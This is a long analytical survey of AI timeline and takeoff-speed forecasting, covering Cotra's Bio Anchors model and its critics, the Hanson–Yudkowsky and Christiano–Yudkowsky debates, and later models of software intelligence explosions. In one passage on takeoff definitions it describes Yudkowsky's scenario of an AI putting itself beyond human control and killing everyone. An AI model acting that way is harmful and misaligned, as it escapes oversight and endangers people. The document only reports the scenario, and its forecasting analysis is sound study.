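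Alexander never quite understood the objection. He says that any forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date from them. I think that is too quick. Unlike the assumption about meteors, the assumption about computing prices is a growth rate that the model needs, and little else in the model changes in its later decades. The rise in probability from 50 percent in 2052 to nearly 80 percent in 2100 therefore depends on Moore's law, much as Nostalgebraist said. In the earlier decades, the forecast depends as much on budgets and algorithms as on Moore's law.

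Almost as an aside, Nostalgebraist also quoted Cotra's admission that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers. Nostalgebraist praised her openness but complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things".

Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used the model in the way Cotra had hoped. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he kept the structure, replaced the inputs he disagreed with and ran it again:

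| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Speed of the AI system compared with a brain | 10 times | about a third | a tenth |
| Combined weight of the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% |
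| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

Hobbhahn thought that the designs behind language models were improving faster than image classifiers had. He also thought Cotra's rate left out software that gets more work out of each chip and the help that AI systems would increasingly give to researchers. He argued that human brains may be larger than an AI system with plenty of data would need to be, because brains have to learn from little data. Only one of his changes, a slower fall in hardware prices, pushed the date later. He withdrew it in 2023 because he had measured chips by a high-precision form of arithmetic that AI developers mostly no longer used. By then his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier.

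His other complaint, which also applied to his own version, was that the model used single values for the halving times of prices and algorithms instead of ranges that could change over time. This made its results look more certain than they were. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes the same criticism and argues that reasonable uncertainty in each of these parameters would widen the final distribution so much that the model might hardly narrow anyone's uncertainty about the date. The comment does credit Cotra with making modest claims and running a sensitivity analysis.

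Widening the ranges in Bio Anchors to reflect more uncertainty could just as well have added probability to the 2020s as to later decades. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue argues that more uncertainty means later dates, because someone who expects AGI soon has a narrow distribution and, if in doubt, should widen it, which moves the median later. Yudkowsky replies with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years from now. It is spread far more widely than Cotra's, but hardly anyone would call it humble, because it implies about 99 percent confidence that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years.

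### What had happened to the inputs by 2025

AI hasn't yet made the economy grow ten times as fast, so nobody can score the 2052 median directly, but the growth rates that went into it can be checked. In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Tom Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's by including AI that speeds up its own development. Crox compared the forecast rates with Epoch AI's estimates from the years since, and Alexander applied the comparison to Bio Anchors too.

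Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, but it grew about 10.7x. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved about 3.0x a year rather than the expected 1.3x. Longer training runs, which neither forecaster had allowed for, added some growth. Both were close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper.

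To see how much this matters, take a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, from the 10^23 FLOP that trained GPT-3 to a requirement of 10^35. That is about ten times the median of Cotra's combined distribution. The wait is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The forecast, as Alexander gives it | 3.6x | 21.6 |
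| The forecast, with the image-classifier rate for algorithms | 4.7x | 18.0 |
| The forecast, with algorithms corrected to 3.0x | 8.3x | 13.0 |
| Epoch AI's estimates for every input | 10.7x | 11.7 |

Counting from 2020, the full correction moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. The algorithmic rate alone accounts for more than eight of those roughly ten years.

This is much simpler than the real model, which uses a distribution of requirements and lets growth slow down. The slowdown is one reason why Cotra's median was 2052 rather than 2042. For the years after 2025, she assumed that budgets would double every two years, compute prices would halve every 2.5 years, and algorithms would halve the compute needed every two years at the fastest. Together, these rates give growth of only about 2.6x a year. She also capped the total gain from algorithms. If someone uses the corrected rates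 but keeps a thousandfold cap, which is within her range, algorithms reach the cap after a little over six years and the wait is 16 years instead of 12. Correcting the forecast therefore means changing an assumption about limits as well as the growth rate.

Cotra's mistake was partly in her reasoning. The image classifiers had improved by about 1.7x a year, and she expected slower progress towards transformative AI because nobody could aim at it directly. The argument was sensible, but she should have expected faster progress. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured rate can differ by a factor of ten between tasks. Progress is slow on easy tasks, such as matching a classifier from 2012, where researchers have already found most of the savings. It is much faster on hard tasks, such as building the best AI in the world.

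Hobbhahn's criticism suggests that ranges would have caught this, and Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis might have marked algorithmic progress as a crucial input. It probably would have, but finding the right value is harder. Epoch AI later estimated growth of 3.0x a year, which means that the requirement halves every seven or eight months. Cotra's shortest halving time was two years, Hobbhahn's aggressive one was a year, and the other evidence Cotra mentioned ran from 13 to 36 months. A Monte Carlo simulation drawing from any of those ranges would never have included Epoch AI's estimate.

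Alexander also reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but this makes the repair sound simpler than it was. Crox's new growth rates moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, Crox also cut the training requirement about 5,000-fold, from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, based on an estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. That estimate was a judgment that Crox acknowledged was hard to ground in evidence, while the growth rates are based on years of data.

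### Was the model repairable?

Alexander thinks this history is good news for forecasting. Cotra assumed that progress would come from more computation, that it would be smooth, and that researchers could measure better algorithms as a multiple of computation. He thinks all three assumptions have held up. Because she wrote the forecast as separate quantities, someone could come back five years later, find the one that was wrong and replace it. He argues that with just two growth rates corrected, the 2020 forecast would have looked remarkable six years later, though he doesn't rule out that the rest was luck.

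He isn't troubled by the stranger anchors either. If you keep only the anchor for a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days, the result barely changes, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

Some readers thought this made things worse. One critic compared it to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10 percent chance of the Second Coming and a 10 percent chance that aliens arrive with better technology. The effects of the two may cancel out, but a government that received this forecast would stop trusting the economist about the remaining 80 percent. The critic pointed out that averaging helps when several methods give noisy measurements of the same quantity. Bio Anchors averages over rival accounts of what AGI requires, which helps only if whoever proposes them knows enough to include one that is roughly right.

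I think this worry is reasonable, but Alexander's observation partly answers it. If removing the evolution anchor hardly moves the median, the estimate of computation in nematode worms didn't make the forecast late. The cancellation can't show that the middle anchor is correct, though, and nobody will know how much computation transformative AI takes until somebody builds it.

Alexander claims some evidence about the middle, saying we can now rule out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds and have moved on to tasks that take hours. But he relies on METR's tests, which measure the length of the tasks a system completes, while Cotra's horizon is about how soon feedback arrives in training. OpenAI's DOTA system had already learned to play games much longer than its horizon, so success on long tasks doesn't rule out a short training horizon.

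The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method arrived. Alexander sees only one relevant break in the trend since 2020, when developers began to let models compute for longer before answering, in about 2024. He doesn't think it was big enough to count. The critic thinks it is exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, because AI kept improving quickly even though training computation grew more slowly from one GPT generation to the next. The term "paradigm shift" is too vague to settle this, but Yudkowsky had given a more precise standard in passing. He said that even a small shift within deep learning would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it made computing costs halve in less than two years. At 3.0x a year, they fall ninefold in two years. He was right by that standard, although the gains came within the kind of AI that he expected to stall.

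The harshest criticism is about accuracy. Yudkowsky expected AGI well before 2050 without using a spreadsheet, and he now looks closer to being right than the 169-page report. One commenter retold the story of a retired engineer who is called in to fix a machine, looks at it for an hour and makes a chalk mark on the faulty part. He bills $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter's point was that an organization can easily commission a long report with equations, but getting it right takes knowledge that the commission doesn't guarantee.

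Bio Anchors is a weaker example of explicit numbers exposing a hidden assumption than it seems, because Cotra had marked the faulty part herself, in her caveats about algorithmic progress. She lacked a better number for the rate of that progress, and so did the critics of 2021 and 2022. Yudkowsky's backward test suggested that the rate was wrong, but he used the test to argue for discarding the model and never proposed a replacement. Nostalgebraist mentioned the rate in passing while concentrating on Moore's law. Hobbhahn did replace the rate, but even his aggressive value was too slow.

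It's also hard to conclude much from one success. In 1999, as a teenager, Yudkowsky forecast that self-improving AI would take off in 2020 and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He mentions this forecast with some embarrassment in his dialogue and asks readers not to hold it against his later arguments. That's fair, but then being closer in 2021 can't prove much about his method either. It also isn't certain that he was closer, because people who call Cotra's median wrong are comparing it with newer forecasts, including the 2030 date from a descendant of her own model. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, the comparison between the two will look different.

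A more suspicious reading is that social pressure had settled the answer in advance. If Cotra had used a faster rate for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. Alexander came to think this less likely, because she had almost no other studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. That answers the charge that she picked a convenient study, but social pressure could still explain why she slowed the rate down when she could have left it alone. Judging by the table of waiting times, using the image-classifier rate unchanged would have removed less than four of the ten years.

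Nobody seems to have noticed one flaw until 2026. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph examined how Cotra had compared the AI of 2020 with the brain. She had estimated that it was about 300 times worse, give or take a factor of ten, though the final model allowed for a tenfold gap. Her evidence included how dialysis machines compare with kidneys, how solar panels compare with leaves, and how much arithmetic a particular chip does per watt. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of this has nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020, so the same comparisons would have given a very similar answer in 2000 and would again in 2040.

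Alexander asked his readers about this problem, "did we all just miss this?" It affects the corrected model as well as the original. The model starts from the compute that training would need with 2020 algorithms, then applies a yearly rate of improvement. If the starting figure doesn't depend on how good algorithms were in 2020, it isn't tied to any year, and correcting the rate doesn't fix that. At 1.3x a year, twenty years of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 190. At 3.0x, the factor would be more than three billion, so getting the starting year right matters far more with the corrected rate than with Cotra's.

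They had been able to read the comparison for more than five years. Publishing an assumption lets outsiders correct it, but they can also make it worse. Hadshar's superforecasters did that with spending, one of the inputs Cotra had roughly right. They forecast slower spending growth, which was the main reason the rerun gave a median of around 2090.

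## Takeoff speed argued in words, 2008 to 2021

Cotra's Bio Anchors report forecast when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, but it left out how much early AI systems might speed up later research. That question is central to the dispute over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. When the report came out, researchers had been arguing about takeoff speed for at least twelve years, mostly through analogies.

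### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

The best-known early exchange took place in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson shared with Yudkowsky. The posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, compared past eras of growth to explain why he expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole world economy. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, and about every 900 years once they farmed. World output came to double about every 15 years in the industrial era. Each of the last two eras grew 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson wrote that another jump of that size would make the economy double every week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks to three months instead, an error readers can find because he printed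 the numbers. He thought the most likely cause of the jump was brain emulation, in which many competing firms would sell and improve computer copies of scanned human brains.

Yudkowsky expected a single AI to leave everyone else behind, an event both men called "foom". He argued that once an AI could improve its own code, each improved version would be better at making the next improvement. People have invented writing and science, but they still think with the same brains. He compared the difference to that between a bond owner who spends the interest every year, whose total earnings grow in a straight line, and one who reinvests it, whose earnings grow exponentially. He thought foom might take a week or two years and refused to be more precise. He would predict that progress would speed up, but not that a doubling time would halve.

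Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent. Hanson gave no calculation for either figure.

Hanson's favorite test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, much as Yudkowsky imagined an AI would. But the team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

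Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little of the work. If a team makes a tool 50 percent better, but the tool accounts for only 5 percent of the team's performance, the team gains just 2.5 percent. If the tool accounts for half, the gain is 25 percent, which is much more likely to lead to another improvement. Kaj Sotala, who summarized the debate for the book, connected this to Amdahl's law from computer science:

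speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

Here *f* is the share of the work that improves and *n* is how many times faster that share becomes. If *f* is 5 percent, even an infinitely fast tool speeds up the team by only about 5 percent. If *f* is 95 percent, the team can become at most 20 times faster. This formula could have been the start of a model, but neither man estimated *f* for AI research.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what human evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains are only about three times the size expected for a primate of our body size, and that successive advances toward humans had not taken evolution longer and longer. He inferred that improving a mind doesn't get sharply harder, at least up to the human level. Hanson thought the important change was that humans could pass on knowledge that had previously died with its owner. If so, the jump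 from chimpanzees to humans was a single gain that an AI might not be able to repeat.

### Why neither could show the other wrong

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. The theory ranked innovations by how deeply they changed the process of improvement, with human culture at the top and cells, sex, writing and science below it. Hanson listed five major events in the fossil record and found that perhaps two belonged to the second rank and none to the first. Farming and industry also seemed to have accelerated growth about as much as the arrival of humans had.

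Yudkowsky answered that growth was the wrong thing to measure. A new kind of wolf, for example, might hunt 20 percent better but burn 10 percent more energy, and the population could shrink as these wolves replaced the old ones. The objection is reasonable, but Yudkowsky had no other measure of how good a design is, so Hanson had no way to test the theory.

Hanson's own forecast was also hard to refute, in his case because it covered such a long period. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model* complained that "within a century or so" was not much of a prediction. The commenter pointed out that if growth jumped in 2130, Hanson would be right, but most of his readers would have died or forgotten the forecast.

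Hanson preferred economists' theories because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky objected that those tests covered only economies run by ordinary human brains, so the theories might not apply once the brains improved. They disagreed about a structural assumption, and more data on past growth couldn't settle the disagreement.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to a crux: whether intelligence depends on a few deep insights or on a huge stock of small ones. Hanson considered a series of twenty insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness. Together they would make it about a million times more effective, which he still thought too little for one AI to take over the world. He saw no evidence that so many powerful insights were waiting to be found. Yudkowsky thought the obvious flaws in human thinking showed plenty of room for improvement, but Hanson replied that seeing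 a flaw doesn't make it easy to fix, and the debate ended without agreement.

### Asking for the returns, 2013 and 2014

Five years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) identified the missing quantity as the return on reinvested cognitive work. This return is how much ability an AI gains by working to improve itself, and how much that gain helps with the next round of improvement.

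He illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Forecasting takeoff speed therefore requires knowing how long each round of improvement takes as well as the return on it.

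Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

- Returns are too low, so each improvement makes the next one smaller and progress fizzles out.
- Returns are just high enough for steady exponential growth, roughly as in Hanson's forecast.
- Returns are much higher, and the AI improves explosively.

Yudkowsky favored the third, largely because of his argument from human evolution, but he didn't estimate the return. He proposed that researchers write each side's view as a set of growth curves, state which curves history had ruled out, and calculate what the remaining ones implied for AI. He expected most of the benefit to come from exposing how people's informal arguments worked. When he announced the report as a successor to the 2008 debate, he invited economists to take up the problem.

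He admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model predicted that AI would not improve explosively, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it, though he would try to be just as skeptical of the parts he liked. According to the report, he and Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the 2008 debate, had median dates for an intelligence explosion that were 45 years apart, and they were still trying to work out why.

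The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem a simple form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might be low around the human level and thought a slow takeoff unlikely, but he had no measurements of either.

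To see how much depends on recalcitrance, suppose that AI does all the research, so that optimization power rises in proportion to the AI's ability, and that ability is growing at a rate of 100 percent a year to begin with:

| Each time ability doubles, recalcitrance | Time until ability is 1,000 times higher |
| --- | --- |
| halves | 1 year |
| stays the same | 7 years |
| doubles | 999 years |
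| quadruples | 500,000 years |

Hanson and Yudkowsky could both have accepted the formula and still chosen different rows. It specified what to measure, which was some progress since 2008, but it gave neither a reason to change his forecast.

### Christiano's definition, 2018

Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, defined slow takeoff by economic output instead. By his definition, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

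At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano expected growth to reach something like 19 percent before it reached 100 percent. He reasoned that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a better one, and that a somewhat worse AI would still have an enormous effect. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception. He wasn't persuaded by the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, because evolution had never selected chimpanzees for doing science, while developers would try to make even weaker AI systems useful.

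The definition made the disagreement testable in principle, because figures for world output would show which side had been right. If output doubled over four years without a one-year doubling, Christiano would have won before the most powerful AI arrived. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that by "slow" he meant smooth, and that a smooth takeoff could well finish sooner in calendar time than a sudden one.

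But output can be a poor guide to AI progress. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could advance gradually and have little effect on total output until just before it transformed the economy. Suppose AI accounts for 2 percent of output and that part grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. Total output rises by 21 percent in the first year and by about 150 percent in the second. Christiano's definition makes this a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a constant rate.

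Large differences in technology can also produce only small differences in output. If AI makes half of all goods ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half, the same spending buys about 1.8 times as much as before. If it makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the same spending still buys only about twice as much.

Yudkowsky raised a more serious objection. In his main scenario, economic growth stays at around 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, so economic statistics give no warning. An AI could also put itself beyond human control months or years before it had much effect on output. People who mainly want to know how much warning they will get could therefore measure output accurately and still miss the danger.

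### The 2021 dialogues and the bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed takeoff speed in a series of written dialogues in late 2021, around the time Yudkowsky published his attack on Bio Anchors. By then they shared most of their vocabulary, and Christiano had already proposed his definition, but they still struggled to find a question about the next few years on which they clearly disagreed. Christiano expected trends to continue fairly smoothly and was eager to bet on them. Yudkowsky thought many trends might continue smoothly until shortly before the end, so he could make few distinctive predictions about the years before then.

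The bet they did find was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level under contest conditions by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. They bet for credit rather than money.

Yudkowsky won. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an AI system had solved five of that year's six problems within the time limit. Both systems scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

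Yudkowsky had given the result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one. If no AI had won gold, the same reader would have moved only slightly towards Christiano, to about 52 percent. Christiano had written in early 2022 that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30 percent to about 50. That is a large change for one contest, but at least he stated it in advance, which nobody had done in 2008.

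The bet was still only loosely connected to takeoff. A gold medal in 2025 is compatible with either order of doublings, and it is little evidence about whether an AI can improve itself. Yudkowsky's 16 percent was also a minimum rather than a confident prediction of a gold medal. The bet mostly tested how soon AI would be good at mathematics, because they could both put a number on that.

### What was still unstated in 2021

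- **The measure of AI ability.** Hanson and Christiano used economic output. Yudkowsky used "optimization power", roughly the ability to find very rare good solutions among a vast number of possibilities. Nobody had a way to convert one into the other.
- **The start and end of takeoff.** Bostrom counted from human-level AI to superintelligence, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains, while Christiano specified only the order of two doublings. Yudkowsky was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would be enough to set off an explosion, but less sure about anything weaker. Tom Davidson's later model measured the time from AI that could do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.
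- **The returns to research.** Neither side had estimated how much more effort each further improvement in AI would take, although the table of recalcitrance shows that this alone can change the answer from a year to half a million.
- **The role of computation.** In 2008 Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI might leap ahead simply by getting more hardware. In 2013 he listed the value of smarter researchers, compared with a thousand times as much computing power, among the questions on which he didn't expect strong data. If AI research depends on large experiments, a shortage of computers could hold back even a brilliant AI researcher.

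## Takeoff speed argued with models, from 2023

Neither side of the 2021 debate had estimated the returns to AI research. Tom Davidson needed an estimate for *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), which extends Bio Anchors.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson defined takeoff as the transition from AI that can do 20 percent of the economy's tasks, by value, to AI that can do all of them. His central guess was that full automation needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation.

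If effective compute grew 3.6x a year, as he expected from existing trends, it would take a little over seven years to cross that gap. But his central estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, as Scott Alexander recounts in *davidson on takeoff speeds*. To cross the gap in three years, effective compute would have to grow about 22x a year on average.

The extra speed comes from a feedback loop. AI that does valuable work attracts investment, so developers buy more compute. The AI also takes over some of the chip design and algorithm research, so each dollar buys more effective compute. Developers can then train systems that do still more of the tasks, including more of the research.

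The loop is weak at first because the research that AI doesn't do limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). AI that does a fifth of the research can make the whole at most 25 percent faster, while AI that does nine tenths can make it up to ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late in the takeoff.

The forecast depends most on how much effective compute full automation requires and how wide the gap is from the starting point to that level. If effective compute grew a steady 22x a year, crossing a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half, and crossing a 100-million-fold gap would take six years. Nobody could measure either input in 2023, because no AI system was near even the starting point. John Crox later reran the model and still set the compute requirement by judgment.

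Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model, and *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, describes a website where visitors can enter their own parameters. Trent Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's report and gave five independent arguments for later dates. He presented the review to Davidson, who encouraged him to publish it.

### The parameter r

Later work concentrated on the software half of the loop. Making new chips requires factories and takes years, but a company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already has. Researchers therefore asked what would happen if AI took over all the work of improving AI software while the hardware stayed the same. They used the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case where progress would then get faster and faster.

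In these models the answer depends mainly on a parameter called r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Suppose r is 2. One doubling of the total effort spent so far then buys two doublings of software, so a single software doubling takes 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, times as much effort as the previous one. But the researchers are now AI systems running on software that is twice as efficient, so they get through twice as much work per month. The next doubling takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or 0.71, times as long as the last. In general:

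time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is the simple case, in which research effort grows in step with software and twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives:

| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 1.7 years |
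| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.1 years |
| 1 | the same time | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 27 years |

Bostrom's recalcitrance is the same idea without a scale. In terms of his formula, r is 1 if recalcitrance stays constant as AI improves, and 0.5 if recalcitrance doubles each time the AI's ability doubles.

With r at 2, the time between doublings shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into the first 21 months. No software can improve forever, so r has to drop below 1 at some point. The question "Will AI explode?" has therefore become whether r is above 1 when AI takes over the research, and how long it stays there. This is much better than the question Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over, because a person can say what evidence would answer it.

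### Estimates on both sides of 1

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed methods for estimating how research effort turns into new ideas, and applied them to several kinds of software. Some of their estimates of r were above 1 and others below. Daniel Eth and Davidson reviewed the evidence on AI in 2025 and thought a software intelligence explosion was a real possibility.

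Later that year Davidson and Thomas Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation with r between 0.4 and 3.6, centered on 1.2. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Both figures depend heavily on the ends of the range. If r is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58 percent chance of being above 1. Lowering the upper end from 3.6 to 2 would reduce that chance to 43 percent.

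The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, such as staff and compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) took efficiency to grow 3x a year and research inputs to grow about 3x a year, so r came out at exactly 1.

Before AI has automated all the research, a high r isn't enough for the loop to sustain itself. More capable AI also has to add enough research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and wrote the condition as a product:

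r × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The last factor is about 6.5, so ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points to the index. With r at 1, each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

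Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on that number, so they made a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. Studies from around that time had not shown a clear productivity gain from AI. A year later, Anthropic's engineers reported getting four times as much done, which works out to 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, and even 9 percent is below the 15 percent threshold. The engineers would have had to report a gain of more than ninefold to reach it.

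That conclusion is sensitive to r, though. Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates of how fast algorithms improve. If research inputs still grow 3x a year, these estimates give:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5x (pretraining, at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3x (pretraining) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5x (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
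| 10x (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The engineers' 9 percent is below the first three thresholds and above the last. The last row doesn't show that the loop is already running by itself, because the 10x estimate is from 2026 and research inputs may have grown much faster than 3x by then. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. But a reader told only that the engineers' figure is below the threshold would not know that one published estimate puts it above.

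The measured gains may also come partly from extra compute, because many algorithms help more at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example, with made-up numbers, of a design that saves 10 percent of the compute in a small training run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. If a company invents the design and then trains far bigger models, it will credit the fourfold gain to its researchers, although much of it came from the extra compute. During a software intelligence explosion, the hardware would be almost fixed, so that part of the gain would disappear and r would be lower.

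Davidson thinks the correction is small, since companies probably compare new algorithms with ones less than a year old. In his illustration, a measured gain of about 3x a year becomes 2.5x with compute held constant. That lowers r by roughly a fifth, which would matter little if r were 3 but would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 1.

Some of the gains may also have little to do with algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on every combination of the public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over those years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used small models and scored them mainly on easy multiple-choice tests, so the ratio may not hold for the largest systems. If it does, r measures mostly how well people collect and filter text. Whether AI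 researchers could keep improving the data with a fixed stock of human writing is a separate question from whether they can invent algorithms.

*GATE* (2025), another model from Epoch AI, covers more of the economy. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of which tasks AI automates and how the economy grows. Companies in the model choose how much to invest, so better AI raises output, which pays for more compute. Anyone can change the parameters or add policies on a public website. Epoch AI calls GATE an integrated assessment model, the term used for the climate models that Pindyck criticized. His objection that every run uses the same equations also applies to GATE.

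Adding the economy also adds inputs that nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues count five more elasticities that their condition needs once output feeds back into compute and data. (An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent.) They found little direct evidence on one of the five, which is how much output grows as AI gets more capable. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not yet affected their firm's productivity or employment.

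### Would a shortage of compute stop the loop?

AI researchers have to test their ideas on computers. If a million automated researchers share the same chips, most of them may be waiting to use them. The 2021 debate had left this point open. Economists had a standard way to express it, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another.

Suppose research combines labor and compute with equal weight:

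progress = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Now multiply the labor by 100 and leave the compute alone:

| σ | Research goes | Limit with unlimited labor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 | no faster | no gain |
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times as fast | none |
| 2 | 30 times as fast | none |

When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, the inputs are complements, and scarce compute eventually stops the gains. The ceiling can still be fairly high, at about five times the original speed when σ is 0.7.

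Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI developers responded as the price of compute changed relative to researchers' wages. In their baseline model, labor and compute came out as strong substitutes, so a software intelligence explosion could happen without more chips. Their second model changed one assumption by requiring useful experiments to be about as large as the biggest training runs of the day. A company whose compute grows tenfold then can't run any more experiments if those runs have also grown tenfold. In this model, σ fell to about zero, meaning extra researchers would be almost useless without extra compute.

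So the same history supports opposite answers, depending on what counts as an experiment. More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, because the disagreement is over how to convert the data into the model's terms. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their result is sensitive to this choice, and they also warn that their measures of wages and research compute are limited. Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test, which would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and measure how much each team got done. They note that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper version, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

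Some later models leave out the dispute over compute bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does more research per chip from AI that can do tasks only people could do before. It states that it covers only the replacement of human thinking by AI and doesn't describe when scarce compute for training or experiments would prevent an explosion. That is a reasonable way to isolate one mechanism, but a result that predicts an explosion can't then count as evidence against the bottleneck.

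### Evidence from inside Anthropic

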